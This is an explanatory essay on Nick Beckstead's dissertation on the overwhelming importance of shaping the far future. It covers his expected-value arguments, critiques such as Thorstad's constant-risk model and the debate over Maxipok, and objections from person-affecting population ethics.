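# Nick Beckstead's argument for the overwhelming importance of shaping the far future

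## The dissertation, its thesis and its influence

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* is the doctoral dissertation of Nick Beckstead, an American philosopher who later oversaw large grants aimed at preventing global catastrophes. He submitted it to Rutgers University in May 2013. In it, he argues that the distant future should count for more than almost anything else when people try to do good. The work belongs partly to population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, and partly to decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty. It is also an early work of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority.

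Larry Temkin, a philosopher known for his paradoxes about ranking outcomes, directed the dissertation. Derek Parfit and Jeff McMahan gave Beckstead comments, John Broome and Nick Bostrom gave extensive early feedback on a few key chapters, and William MacAskill read every chapter.

### The thesis and the rough argument

Beckstead's Main Thesis is that, for the world as a whole, the most important thing in expectation is to choose whatever has the best expected effect on "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop", looking ahead millions, billions and even trillions of years.

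"In expectation" refers to expected value, which is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A programme with a one-in-ten chance of saving 1,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 100 lives saved, the same as a programme certain to save 100. Beckstead needs this concept because nobody can be sure of improving the far future. People can at most make a good future somewhat more likely, and he values that increase in proportion to how good the future might be.

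His support for the thesis is what he calls the rough future-shaping argument:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may survive that long, the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would be expected to alter the course of later development by more than a ridiculously small amount.
4. If the expected value of the future is astronomically great, and humanity can alter its course by that much, then the Main Thesis is true.

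The Main Thesis follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. Beckstead counts even a one-millionth improvement in the future, in expectation, as "not-ridiculously-small". Most of his philosophical effort goes into the step from a possibly long future to an enormously valuable one. He later reconstructs the argument for this step from four assumptions about how the value of history depends on the value of its parts.

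Beckstead uses words such as "important" and "best" to refer only to good and bad consequences for the world. He does not ask whose duty it is to shape the future, how much the living must sacrifice for it, or how it weighs against justice and special obligations. When he lectured on the dissertation in August 2013, a participant raised the question of great sacrifices by people today. He did not commit himself to supporting them, according to the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's write-up, *Nick Beckstead Gives Lecture on Shaping the Far Future*.

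The claim is also about priorities for the world as a whole. What individuals should do varies much more, and Beckstead thinks a general claim about them would be harder to justify. He also doesn't want everyone to think about the year one billion. A financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on every trade. Similarly, "maximize predictable benefits to people alive today" could be better advice, even though he thinks its theoretical basis is worse. He uses "humanity" to include any valuable successors, not only *Homo sapiens*. His argument would be hard to make without this broader definition, since most species die out within ten million years.

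Beckstead says he is not very confident in the thesis. He calls the supporting arguments highly speculative, and claims only that the thesis could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it less credence than they should. His doubts are still compatible with the title, because "overwhelming" describes how much would be at stake if he is right, not how likely he is to be right.

### Trajectories and kinds of benefit

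Beckstead uses "the world's trajectory" to mean a rough summary of how things unfold over time. He suggests picturing graphs of wealth, technology, happiness, the state of science and how well things are going overall, each plotted against time.

Suppose a doctor cures a child's blindness. The child has a better life, and Beckstead calls fairly short-run, fairly predictable gains like this proximate benefits. The child also grows up to be a more productive worker, the parents have more free time, and the school spends less on teaching. Other people gain from these changes and pass some of the gain on. Beckstead calls these further effects ripple effects. Many economies have grown steadily for about 200 years, which he takes as some evidence that such gains compound. If they do, the total effect on later generations might be much larger than the benefit to the child.

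Often an action's ripple effects only speed up development, so the world follows the same path a bit sooner. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, somebody else would have done so later. A trajectory change alters the path itself. One of Beckstead's examples is the US Constitution. A specific group of men could easily have written a different document, and the one they wrote is hard to amend, so their choices persist. Preventing an existential catastrophe (premature extinction, or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential) would be an extreme trajectory change, while losing a well-loved species of dolphin would be a very small one.

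The historical examples cover much shorter periods than the thesis requires. The US Constitution is under 250 years old, and even the rise of Christianity, another of his cases, goes back only two thousand years. Beckstead acknowledges that the effects that interest him are far more persistent than standard examples of path dependence, such as the QWERTY keyboard, and he doubts that many present institutions will survive unchanged into the far future. He finds it believable that values, norms and political systems will still show the effects of what happens now. His argument depends heavily on this conjecture for smaller trajectory changes, but not for extinction, which is undoubtedly permanent.

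Such changes are also hard to predict. Nobody at the time could have foreseen the long-run effects of Jesus's life. Beckstead therefore distinguishes targeted efforts, such as deflecting an asteroid, from broad ones, such as better education for talented young people, and he leaves open which do more good. Many readers will dislike two of his conclusions. He came to think that preventing suffering on factory farms matters much less, relative to other causes, than he had believed, because he expects it to have very few ripple effects. He also found it more plausible that saving a life in a rich country is substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because rich countries innovate more and their workers produce more.

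Both conclusions depend on guesses about ripple effects, and Beckstead writes that no one knows how far, or how positively, ordinary actions affect the far future. Jacy Anthis, commenting under GiveWell's *The moral value of the far future* (2014), made the opposite guess about animals, because campaigns on their behalf may change social values and the future may contain vast numbers of nonhuman sentient beings. Someone could accept the whole rough argument and still agree with Anthis.

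### Parfit and Bostrom

Parfit had made the central comparison in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He asked readers to consider three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people, he thought, see the greater difference between peace and the war that kills 99%. Parfit believed that the difference between 99% and 100% was very much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would fill a fraction of a second. (For 5,000 years out of a billion, it comes to about 0.4 seconds.)

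The step from peace to the first war kills 99% of everyone alive, while the step from the first war to the second kills only the last 1%. Anyone who finds the second step worse must be counting something other than the deaths, namely the people who will never live and what they would have achieved. The example does not prove that those losses count. A reader who thinks that nobody is harmed by never existing can still hold the common view that the first step is worse, and Beckstead spends a chapter on that reply.

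Bostrom took the thought further in "Astronomical Waste" (2003). If humanity settles space, the number of possible lives is so large that, on an expected-value calculation, the possibility far outweighs other moral considerations. In later work he concluded that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration when we act out of impersonal concern for humankind, a rule he named Maxipok. As Beckstead reads him, Bostrom accepts a version of the rough argument and adds the empirical claim that the best way to shape the far future is to reduce existential risk. Beckstead does not commit himself to that claim, but he calls risk reduction potentially the most attractive option, partly because it does not require much knowledge of how the far future will turn out, and partly because markets, governments and philanthropists have weak incentives to deal with the threats.

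Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers anything that stops humanity far short of its potential, which presumably includes permanent stagnation. Holden Karnofsky pointed out in a post for the charity evaluator GiveWell, which he co-founded, that "minimize existential risk" could then cover almost any contribution to human empowerment. Beckstead's position still differs from Bostrom's on partial losses. In an email exchange that he published in 2014, Beckstead imagined badly managed climate change making the future 1% worse forever. That loss would fall well short of an existential catastrophe, but in a big enough civilisation it could still outweigh every short-term consideration.

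### Intuitions as noisy data

Very few people rank the far future above nearly everything else, so Beckstead has to explain how so many could be mistaken. He does so in chapter 2, using curve fitting in science as his model. A scientist has scattered measurements and wants to know the curve behind them. A sufficiently wiggly curve will pass through every point, but it usually predicts badly because it also fits the measurement errors. A straight line that misses some points may predict better. Beckstead applies this model literally to ethics, with moral intuitions as the measurements and complete moral theories as the candidate curves.

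Beckstead's framework is Bayesian. A theory's probability given the evidence is proportional to its prior probability (how plausible it was beforehand) times its likelihood (how probable the observed intuitions would be if the theory were true). The more error one expects in the intuitions, the more weight one should give the prior.

It also matters whether the errors are independent. Random errors tend to average out over many intuitions, but a shared bias does not. If an intuition is right 60% of the time, the figure Beckstead uses, and one theory contradicts it while a rival respects it, the odds on the first theory against the rival fall to 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, of what they were. Five such misses with independent errors would cut the odds to about 13% of their starting level, while five variations on one thought experiment, all with the same source of error, would leave them near two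 thirds.

Beckstead therefore advises judging a theory on its whole record rather than dropping it over one or two striking counterexamples, but he allows exceptions. Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by average well-being, so it implies that a hell full of people in agony gets better if many more people who suffer slightly less are added. He thinks this counterexample can justify rejecting the theory because its supporters had not considered this kind of case, they never intended the verdict, and people are rightly confident that adding bad lives is bad.

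Beckstead offers three kinds of evidence that moral intuitions are this unreliable. One is history. Whole societies were confidently wrong about slavery and the treatment of women, and philosophers did not reliably do better (Aristotle defended slavery). Another is proofs that some compelling moral judgments contradict each other. In one of Temkin's sequences, two people receive painful shocks for nine years, then four people for 8.1 years, and so on, with twice as many people each time and 90% of the duration. Each step looks worse than the last. Yet after 200 steps, about 10^60 people each suffer for roughly a fifth of a second, which looks better than the first outcome.

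The remaining evidence comes from psychology. In the study that matters most for the later argument, Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues (1997) described two programmes, each of which would provide enough clean water to save 4,500 Rwandan refugees from cholera. One would serve a camp of 250,000 people and the other a camp of 11,000. Participants significantly preferred the programme for the smaller camp, where 4,500 people were 41% of the population instead of 1.8%. Beckstead regards this as a plain mistake. He notes that if proportions mattered in themselves, Oxfam could strengthen everyone's duty to help just by dividing a large camp into smaller ones. He later uses the same bias to explain why another billion good years can seem less important after a very long history than after a short one.

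A sceptic may suspect that he picked a method to suit his conclusion. The biases he lists all make people undervalue the far future: they are insensitive to large numbers, prefer identifiable victims to statistical ones, favour the near term, and neglect differences between small probabilities. At least one of these biases is less one-sided than he suggests. People considering a single risk will pay about the same to insure against a chance of 1 in 100,000 as against 1 in 10 million. Beckstead infers that they undervalue small reductions in the chance of catastrophe. The finding fits equally well with the idea that they overvalue the tiniest risks, which would make bets with a tiny chance of success look better than they are.

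Beckstead conceded part of the point within months. In a July 2013 interview, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, Muehlhauser asked what he wished he had included, and Beckstead answered that chapter 2 was unbalanced. He had described how intuition fails but not how attempts to correct it with theory fail, which he compared to writing about market failure without mentioning government failure. He listed six considerations on the other side. Much explicit moral reasoning may just be defending conclusions that people already hold. Moral philosophers' departures from common sense have rarely been improvements, with the early utilitarians as a possible exception. He suspected that little moral progress has come from using theory to correct intuition. Patching intuitions is like patching software one does not understand. People cope with inconsistency tolerably well. Most attempts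 to improve on cultural common sense, like most attempts at innovation, probably fail.

Beckstead must also discount the intuitions that support his own side. His arguments against rival views in chapters 4 and 5 rely largely on readers' reactions to hypothetical cases. He is consistent, since he scores every view against a long list of cases and admits that his own does badly on some. This makes the method fairer than a sceptic might fear, but it only removes one quick reason for dismissing the thesis, that it sounds absurd, and the positive reasons for accepting it have to come from his assumptions about value.

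### Influence

The clearest evidence of the dissertation's influence is in philosophy. Beckstead restated its argument in "A Brief Argument for the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future", a chapter in *Effective Altruism: Philosophical Issues*, edited by Hilary Greaves and Theron Pummer (Oxford University Press, 2019). According to the chapter's abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, he argues that the best available interventions get most of their expected value from their long-run effects. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney cite both the dissertation and the chapter for this thesis.

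In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) name two precedents for their argument. Bostrom argued from total utilitarianism, on which the value of an outcome is the sum of everyone's well-being, and Beckstead argued from "a somewhat broader set of assumptions". Greaves and MacAskill present their own case as more rigorous and as compatible with a much broader range of views.

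In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill make Beckstead's claim about what matters most more precise by stating two conditions on the most important decisions people face today. Every option that is near-best overall must be near-best for the far future, and it must do much more good there than in the near future. They start the far future after about 100 years, a far less demanding horizon than Beckstead's millions of years. To support the thesis, they compare the best long-run benefits available without net near-term harm with the best near-term benefits. They take insecticide-treated bednets as a rough upper limit on near-term benefits, at about $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. By comparison, a 0.01% credence that biological humans fill the Milky Way adds at least 10^32 to the expected number of future lives. They also defend a version of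 the thesis about what people ought to do, a question Beckstead had set aside, and describe that part as new.

Beckstead's influence on funding is harder to establish, because a funder can evidently care about extinction risk without believing that the future is of astronomical value. In the 2014 emails he pressed Karnofsky with arguments from the dissertation. Karnofsky replied that he would limit the weight he gave any such model of the far future and treat it as one moderate consideration among others. He also suggested that valuing the prevention of extinction at about five times the world's population would lead to most of the same conclusions. Beckstead first answered that refuges, shelters from which survivors could rebuild, would look pointless on Karnofsky's figure but interesting on his own. He then calculated that, on Karnofsky's figure, with 10 billion people and a 1% risk of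 doom, a $1 billion refuge that removed a thousandth of that risk would cost $2,000 per life-equivalent saved. He doubted that refuges would really work so well, but he withdrew the claim that they would look pointless on Karnofsky's figure.

That July, Karnofsky replied publicly to Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" in GiveWell's post on the far future, which mentions Beckstead only as someone he had talked to. At the end of 2014, Beckstead joined Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker that grew out of GiveWell and is now called Coefficient Giving. Beckstead (2015), in *The Long-Term Significance of Reducing Global Catastrophic Risks*, explained the organisation's interest in such risks using vocabulary familiar from the dissertation. In the text on GiveWell's blog, a major reason is that a severe catastrophe might change civilisation's long-term trajectory for the worse. But he distinguished Open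 Philanthropy's work from the view that the far future overwhelms all else and that only extinction would do lasting damage. The organisation also worked on lesser catastrophes.

Beckstead later oversaw much of its research and grantmaking on catastrophic risks. In November 2021 he became chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the charitable arm of a cryptocurrency exchange, and ran its Future Fund. He resigned with the rest of the fund's team a year later, when FTX collapsed. These posts gave him a say over a great deal of money, but they do not show that the Main Thesis was the basis for any particular grant. The 2014 and 2015 documents suggest that his colleagues wanted reasons that did not depend on it.

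The biographical entry on Beckstead on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, reports that people often credit the dissertation as an important early contribution to longtermism. Some of this credit is retrospective, since the word "longtermism" dates from around 2017, four years after the dissertation. Some of it also rests on reputation. *Thoughts on “The Case for Strong Longtermism”*, a 2021 forum post, was written by someone who had not read the dissertation but had heard that it was, or perhaps still is, the best work on the subject. Similarities to later work are also weak evidence of influence. Toby Ord's *Shaping humanity’s longterm trajectory* treats the value of the future as the area under a curve, and the value of changing its course as the area between two curves. This looks like Beckstead's graphs with the mathematics added, and Beckstead thanked Ord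 for comments in 2013, but the two were colleagues and the idea could have started with either of them.

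## The four assumptions and the arithmetic

Beckstead argues that a possibly long future could be enormously valuable by adding up the value of its periods. He imagines a computer program that takes in a possible history of the world and estimates how good it is. It divides history into periods of, say, 100 or 10,000 years, scores each one by how well things go in it, and combines the scores. Different divisions would give somewhat different totals. He accepts this because he wants an approximation for cases people might really face, not a final theory of population ethics. He also says very little about how to score a single period, so people who disagree about what makes a century go well can still use the method.

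### Why the periods add up

The most important assumption is Period Independence, which says that, by and large, what a period adds to the value of history does not depend on how other periods go. A good century may cause better ones after it, but that benefit counts toward the value of the later centuries. Beckstead denies that history as a whole has a "shape" that matters in the way some philosophers think the shape of a life does. They think a life that starts badly and improves is better than one that declines, even if both contain the same total well-being. Without Period Independence, the millionth good century might add almost nothing.

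His main reason comes from a story about asteroid defence. World leaders commission a cost-benefit analysis of a system for deflecting asteroids and decide that it is well worth building, mostly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that life on Earth was planted by people who now live in an unreachable region of spacetime, and that long ago a great many of these people had wonderful lives. The leaders conclude that the universe has already contained so much value that the system matters much less than they thought. Beckstead calls this ending Our Surprising History. He finds the leaders' reaction unreasonable and thinks the news should make no difference to their decision.

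The case tests whether it matters how much value there has already been. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of dependence, such as whether history goes better if it improves over time, reaches high peaks or has variety between ages. On these, Beckstead argues more practically that if humanity survives, conditions will probably improve and the peaks probably lie ahead, so some of these concerns would make survival more important. He cannot tell whether concern for variety and equality between ages would make it more or less important.

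Additionality says that a period with people living good lives is better than a period in which nothing of value happens. If it were false, an empty future might be no worse than a flourishing one. Beckstead argues that the program should be able to score a period by looking only at what happens in it. The good things happening now make the present better than an empty period, so similar things should make a later period better than an empty one too. The assumption excludes strict person-affecting views, which hold that the good life a person would have is no reason to create them. A moderate version that gives such lives less weight would reduce the total by some fraction, which matters little if the total is large enough.

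Temporal Impartiality says that the value of a period does not depend on when it occurs. In an example Beckstead borrows from Parfit, someone buries broken glass in a forest, and a child steps on it either 10 or 110 years later, suffering the same injury in both cases. A discount rate of 5% a year makes the earlier injury about 130 times as bad, which is very hard to believe. At that rate, everything after the first 100 years of an endless, equally good future would count for less than 1% of its value, so the far future could never matter much.

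Some economists defend discounting by arguing that people prefer benefits sooner and governments should respect that preference. Beckstead replies that this argument concerns what governments should do given people's wishes, not what people should want. Others say that without discounting, the living would owe too much to later generations. He thinks this is a reason to limit how much morality can demand, not a reason to care less about later generations. Ord adds that in experiments people are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefits go to others. These replies don't count against discounting money, which can be worth less later because its recipients will be richer.

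The remaining assumption, Risk Neutrality, is that the value of an uncertain prospect equals its expected value. Any given project will almost certainly do very little for civilisation's long-term prospects, so Beckstead needs a one-in-a-million chance of securing the future to be worth a millionth as much as securing it. In this chapter he defends the assumption much less than the others, mainly presenting it as the simplest way to complete the argument. He discusses the problems it causes in the last part of the dissertation.

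### Ten billion expected years

How long might the future be? Beckstead thinks it would be overconfident to put humanity's chance of lasting Earth's remaining billion habitable years below 1% or above 99%, and to be conservative he uses 1%. After that, most of the expected time comes from settling space. There are about 10^13 stars in our supercluster, and some stars will burn for as long as 100 trillion years. Civilisations around many stars would also be hard to wipe out, since it would take many separate disasters or a cosmological one. He gives this outcome another 1%, on condition that humanity first lasts the billion years. So:

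1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion expected years.

One line of the dissertation has 10 trillion where it should have 100 trillion, but the total is correct. Ten billion years is 100 million centuries. If future centuries go at least as well as the last one, the future is at least 100 million times as important as everything that happened in the last 100 years.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million then adds 10,000 expected years, or 100 centuries. Beckstead compares this with a dramatic worldwide victory that makes the present century go twice as well, which is worth one extra century. The cut in risk is therefore worth 100 times as much, before counting ripple effects. He thinks humanity could achieve a cut of that size because it has already tracked most of the large asteroids near Earth, reduced its nuclear arsenals and set up disease surveillance, and could do more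 of each.

The margin depends heavily on space settlement. *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, a forum reply to the critic Émile Torres, argues that the argument still works if humanity never leaves Earth. With Beckstead's cautious figure, it does not clearly work. A 1% chance of lasting a billion years is 10 million expected years, so a one-in-a-million cut in risk adds only ten years, much less than doubling the value of this century. With a 50% chance of lasting that long, the cut would add 500 years, which is more than doubling the value of this century would add, but only five times as much.

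### If every century is dangerous

The philosopher David Thorstad accepts this way of adding up value, at least for the sake of argument, and attacks the sum anyway. In *High risk, low reward* (2023), he starts from a simple model that he credits to Ord. Every century that humanity gets through is worth v, and every century carries the same risk r of extinction. The chance of getting through one century is 1 − r, the chance of getting through two is (1 − r)^2, and so on, so the expected value of the future is

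v[(1 − r) + (1 − r)^2 + (1 − r)^3 + ...] = v(1 − r)/r.

Now suppose that someone removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks alone. The chance of surviving this century rises by fr. If humanity does survive it, this century and the later ones are together worth v/r in expectation. The gain is therefore

fr × v/r = fv.

The level of risk cancels out of the calculation. If the risk is 20% per century, halving this century's risk raises the chance of survival by 10 percentage points and protects a future worth 5v, so the gain is 0.5v, or half a century's value. If the risk is 2% per century, halving this century's risk raises the chance by one point and protects a future worth 50v, so the gain is the same. Even eliminating this century's risk would gain only v, the value of one century.

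Beckstead's one-in-a-million reduction in risk is absolute, so in this model it is worth a millionth of v/r. At 20% risk per century, that is about four and a half hours, not 10,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, points out that constant risk might be much lower than people assume, perhaps ten times lower, which would raise the value to about two days.

More optimistic versions of the model raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the value of each century grows in proportion to its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's 20% risk is worth half a century. If someone could remove a tenth of the risk in every future century, the gain would be only five-ninths of a century. Thorstad finds that the best hope for people who think present risk is high is the time of perils hypothesis, on which risk is high now but will soon fall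 to a very low level. If risk is 20% for two centuries and 0.1% after that, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16 centuries. But the figure drops to 2.8 if the dangerous period lasts ten centuries and to 0.1 if it lasts fifty, because humanity would probably not survive the period even with the reduction.

He doubts that risk will fall so far, so soon. People usually think present risk is high because technology has become so destructive, and future technology will be more powerful. Hopes that humanity will become wiser lack detail. Greater political unity would help, but even uniting the whole world would give a country with 5% of its population only 20 times as many people to protect, and he thinks the argument needs a much bigger change. He sets aside the possibility that AI could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single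 entity.

Beckstead had anticipated part of this. He wrote that if a long future is possible, humanity must be able to reach a state in which the risk of destruction in a given century is extremely small, perhaps through very effective surveillance technology or political institutions. But the possibility of a long future doesn't mean we will get one. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* makes the stronger reply that even a modest chance of reaching such a state is enough to undermine Thorstad's result. The result holds only if the chance of getting risk down to essentially zero is itself essentially zero, which seems very hard to justify.

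If we give just 1% credence to risk staying at 20% for two centuries and then falling to one in a million per century, that possibility alone makes removing a tenth of this century's risk worth about 160 centuries. Thorstad's formula is therefore correct for a known, constant risk, but when the risk is uncertain, a small chance of a very safe future can account for nearly all the expected value.

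Beckstead's own calculation requires an even lower risk. A hundred trillion years is a trillion centuries, but a civilisation facing a one-in-a-million risk each century would last about a million centuries on average. To have a good chance of lasting a trillion centuries, it would need the risk to fall to around one in a trillion per century. Beckstead's 1 in 10,000 is in effect the probability he gives to the risk falling that low. The independence of distant settlements gives him a reason to take the possibility seriously, but the 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and the result of the calculation scales with it.

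### Trajectory changes and Maxipok

Beckstead concludes from this sum that what matters most is producing positive trajectory changes and avoiding negative ones. This is a broader priority than Maxipok, Bostrom's rule of putting existential risk first, which the sum seems to support. Making the entire future one millionth better is worth as much as a one-in-a-million cut in the risk of losing it. A lasting change in values or social norms could do that without coming anywhere near an existential catastrophe. Preventing a catastrophe would achieve more, but such a change may be much easier to bring about. Beckstead (2013) made the same case to the effective altruism movement in May of that year, in *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*.

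Ord reaches nearly the same equivalence with his curves. He calls a permanent proportional improvement an "enhancement". Raising humanity's chance of surviving near-term dangers from 80% to 81% multiplies the expected value of the future by 81/80, the same increase as making every future moment 1.25% better. Whether it is better to reduce risk or pursue an enhancement then depends only on which offers the larger percentage increase.

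But Ord adds a condition that makes Beckstead's smaller changes look harder to achieve. An enhancement counts only if it would never have happened otherwise. If later generations would have adopted the better norm anyway, the benefit is temporary. Extinction meets this test easily, because nobody can reverse it later.

In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi side with Beckstead and argue that following Maxipok can do harm. In their example, governments can form a strong world government that cuts the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but also entrenches authoritarian control and makes civilisation 5% worse at all future times. If a future in which humanity survives without the world government is worth 100, refusing it has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has an expected value of 95, yet anyone following Maxipok would accept. The example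 also raises a difficulty for Beckstead's reply to the constant-risk problem, since he suggests surveillance and powerful institutions as ways to make a long future safe.

Maxipok would still be a good rule if nearly all likely futures were either close to the best possible or close to worthless. Bostrom said that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely outcomes fall into two such groups, and he suggested that many good enough civilisations would eventually approach the best course. MacAskill and Assadi doubt this. An immortal dictator might learn what is good but not care about it. Different groups might also divide up space and only some use their share well, so the future's value could fall anywhere between the two extremes.

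They also think civilisation is at least as likely to lock in its values, institutions or division of resources this century as to go extinct, perhaps through AI systems that enforce a constitution indefinitely. Their case for lasting effects other than existential catastrophe depends heavily on this estimate, which is a matter of judgment.

Commenters under *Against Maxipok*, the forum summary of the paper, raised two good objections. Bostrom offered Maxipok as a rule of thumb, so a critic has to show that another rule would guide people better, not just give a counterexample. Rival governments may also find it easier to agree not to end the world than to agree on which values to entrench.

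MacAskill and Trammell (2025), in *The basic case for better futures*, treat the value of the future as roughly the chance of surviving this century without a near-total loss of value, multiplied by how good the future will be if we do. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance is 80% and that a surviving civilisation would achieve 10% of what it could. Raising the chance to 100% would make the future 1.25 times as valuable, while raising the 10% to 20% would double its value. They conclude that the two kinds of work are of comparable priority. *Introducing Better Futures*, from the same series, concedes that improving the futures in which we survive is probably less tractable. Beckstead's broader rule is right about what to count, but the choice between projects depends on tractability, about which there is little evidence.

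### Faster development and cluelessness

Speeding up development looks much less important at first. People could bring progress forward by decades at best, against the 10,000 expected years from a tiny cut in risk. Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste*, had likewise concluded that utilitarians should maximise the safety of technological development and not its pace. But faster development may itself change the risk, and Beckstead gives a speculative calculation. Suppose there is a 1% chance of war between major nuclear powers in the next 100 years, a 1% chance that such a war becomes a major nuclear war, and a 1% chance that this kills everyone. If humanity gets through the same stage of development in 99 years, the chance of war falls by 1% of its value. Then:

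1% × 1% × 1% × 1% × 10 billion years = 100 expected years.

So one year of faster progress is worth 100 expected years through its effect on this one risk. Beckstead admits that someone else's calculation might give 100 fewer years, and claims only that the effects are unlikely to cancel out.

Ord describes one way faster progress could have negative value. If humanity is going to destroy itself with some future technology, and faster progress brings that technology forward along with everything else, then moving history forward by a year removes a year of civilisation. The result improves if the faster path also skips a year's worth of danger, as in Beckstead's example.

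Philosophers call this predicament cluelessness, where we have reasons to expect an action's long-run effects to be large but no good way of telling whether they are good or bad overall. The objection stands even if the effects don't cancel out. If plus 100 years and minus 100 years are equally credible, the size of the effect gives us a reason to investigate, as Beckstead himself concludes, but no reason to speed up or slow down.

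This problem is smaller for targeted projects such as asteroid deflection, but it still applies. Thorstad reports that some prominent writers on existential risk, including Ord, oppose research into deflection because people might use the technology to steer asteroids towards Earth. This casts more doubt on the premise that we can expect to improve the future than on the claim that the future is very valuable.

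### Lives in rich and poor countries

Beckstead's most criticised passage relies on the same link between development and the far future. He suggests that saving a life in a rich country may matter substantially more than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal", because rich countries have more innovation and higher productivity.

Torres quoted three sentences of the passage in the magazine *Current Affairs* and argued that such thinking reinforces racial subordination and white privilege. *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism* calls this a particularly egregious case of selective quotation, because Beckstead was discussing how lives affect future generations, not how much they are worth in themselves. That reading is fair, but it does not remove the worry about what people might do with the conclusion.

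Commenters under *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* disagreed about how much difference the qualification makes. Saving a life in a rich country costs orders of magnitude more, so other things are far from equal. If it costs 100 times as much, the total benefit, including ripple effects, would have to be 100 times as large to break even. One defender noted that Beckstead gave his own money to global health. Others replied that his motives were not the issue, and that he should have warned readers about neglecting global poverty and about arguments for favouring people like oneself. Another suggested that inequality may cause instability, in which case helping the rich first could have bad ripple effects.

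Beckstead's own doubts about faster development further weaken the passage. Innovation and productivity are reasons to save the life in the rich country only if faster development is good for the far future, and he had admitted that it might be bad. If it is bad, the same reasoning favours saving the life in the poor country.

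## Whether extra people and extra ages count for less

Two kinds of views in population ethics would undermine Beckstead's calculation. On a person-affecting view, the interests of people whose existence depends on our choices count for less, or for nothing, so most possible future lives add little value. On a capped or diminishing value model, future lives count, but each further age of flourishing adds less value than the one before. Beckstead argues that both are less plausible than his own assumptions, and that the far future is still very important on their most plausible versions.

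### Nobody is worse off for never having been born

Suppose a couple could have a child who would live happily, and that having the child would be neutral for the couple and for everyone else. The argument that this would not make the world better has two premises. The first is that one outcome is better than another only if it is better for somebody. The second is that existing can't be better for a person than never existing, because if a person is never born, there is nobody for whom that is worse. So having the child would be better for no one, and therefore would not make the world better.

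Beckstead replies that the same reasoning leads to a conclusion hardly anyone can believe. Parfit imagined a child so ill that it would live for only a few years, in pain that nobody could fully relieve. If existence can't be better for someone than non-existence, it can't be worse either, because someone who never exists can't be better off. Creating this child would then make nothing worse, as long as it affected no one else.

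Most people who like person-affecting views therefore want an asymmetry, on which creating a miserable life is bad but creating a happy one is not good. One defence is that the miserable child, once born, can complain about its life, while a happy child who is never born can't complain about missing out. Beckstead answers that the happy child, once born, has the opposite of a complaint, and he sees no theoretical reason to count only complaints. When the same people exist either way, counting complaints and counting gains give the same ranking. Suppose Bob would have 5 units of well-being under one plan and 20 under another, while Tom would have 15 and 10. The first plan gives Bob a complaint of 15 and Tom a gain of 5, and the second reverses these, so the second plan has both the smaller complaint and the larger gain. The asymmetry therefore has to rest on intuitions about cases in which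 different people would exist.

### Testing the views on cases

Person-affecting views differ about who is "extra" and how much extra people count. Extra people may be those who don't exist yet, those who never will, or those who exist in only some of the available outcomes. On strict views, their interests don't count, and on moderate views they count for less. Symmetric views treat good and bad extra lives alike, while on asymmetric views only the good lives are ignored or discounted and the bad ones count in full.

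Strict views are least plausible when applied to extinction. In Voluntary Extinction, everyone agrees to have no children, nobody minds, and everyone alive ends up slightly better off. On a strict view, this is an improvement. In Mostly Good or Extinction, the choice is between an empty future and one in which nearly everyone has an excellent life but a very small percentage have a disease that makes life not worth living. On a strict asymmetric view, only the sufferers count, so extinction is better. Some people accept that verdict because they think happiness for some can never make up for misery for others, but that is different from thinking that extra people don't count.

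The case that most favours person-affecting views is Sight or Paid Pregnancy. A philanthropist can either restore the sight of ten blind people or pay couples to have ten children they would not otherwise have had. The children would have sight and much else that makes a life good, so if they count in full, paying the couples looks better. Beckstead admits that this conclusion is hard to believe and that views like his have trouble avoiding it. He still thinks that what person-affecting views imply about extinction is worse. One might trust the philanthropist case more because it is closer to ordinary life, but he replies that a theory for judging civilisation's long-term prospects has to give sensible answers about extinction.

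It is hard to find a weight for extra people that makes a moderate view work. Parfit described two medical programmes that would each result in 1,000 fewer children with a certain disability. One treats women who are already pregnant. The other advises women with a temporary condition to wait two months before conceiving, so that different children are born. The programmes seem equally good. But if extra people get half weight, treating the pregnant women is about twice as good. This suggests that the weight should be close to full, while the Sight or Paid Pregnancy case suggests that it should be low.

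Beckstead tests low weights with the Risk-Averse Mother. A woman can give her future child either a neutral life for certain or a gamble, with a 95% chance of a flourishing life worth 100 and a 5% chance of a bad life worth −100. If good extra lives get 5% weight and bad ones full weight, the gamble is worth

0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.75 − 5 = −0.25.

The neutral life is worth 0, so on this view the mother should choose it. Beckstead thinks that is clearly wrong. But the margin is thin, since at a weight of 6% the gamble is worth +0.7. Some parents would also refuse a one-in-twenty chance of such misery, whatever their theory. Beckstead's version for strict views is more convincing, because the chance of a bad life is only 1 in 10,000. A strict asymmetric view still favours the neutral life, since it gives the flourishing one no weight.

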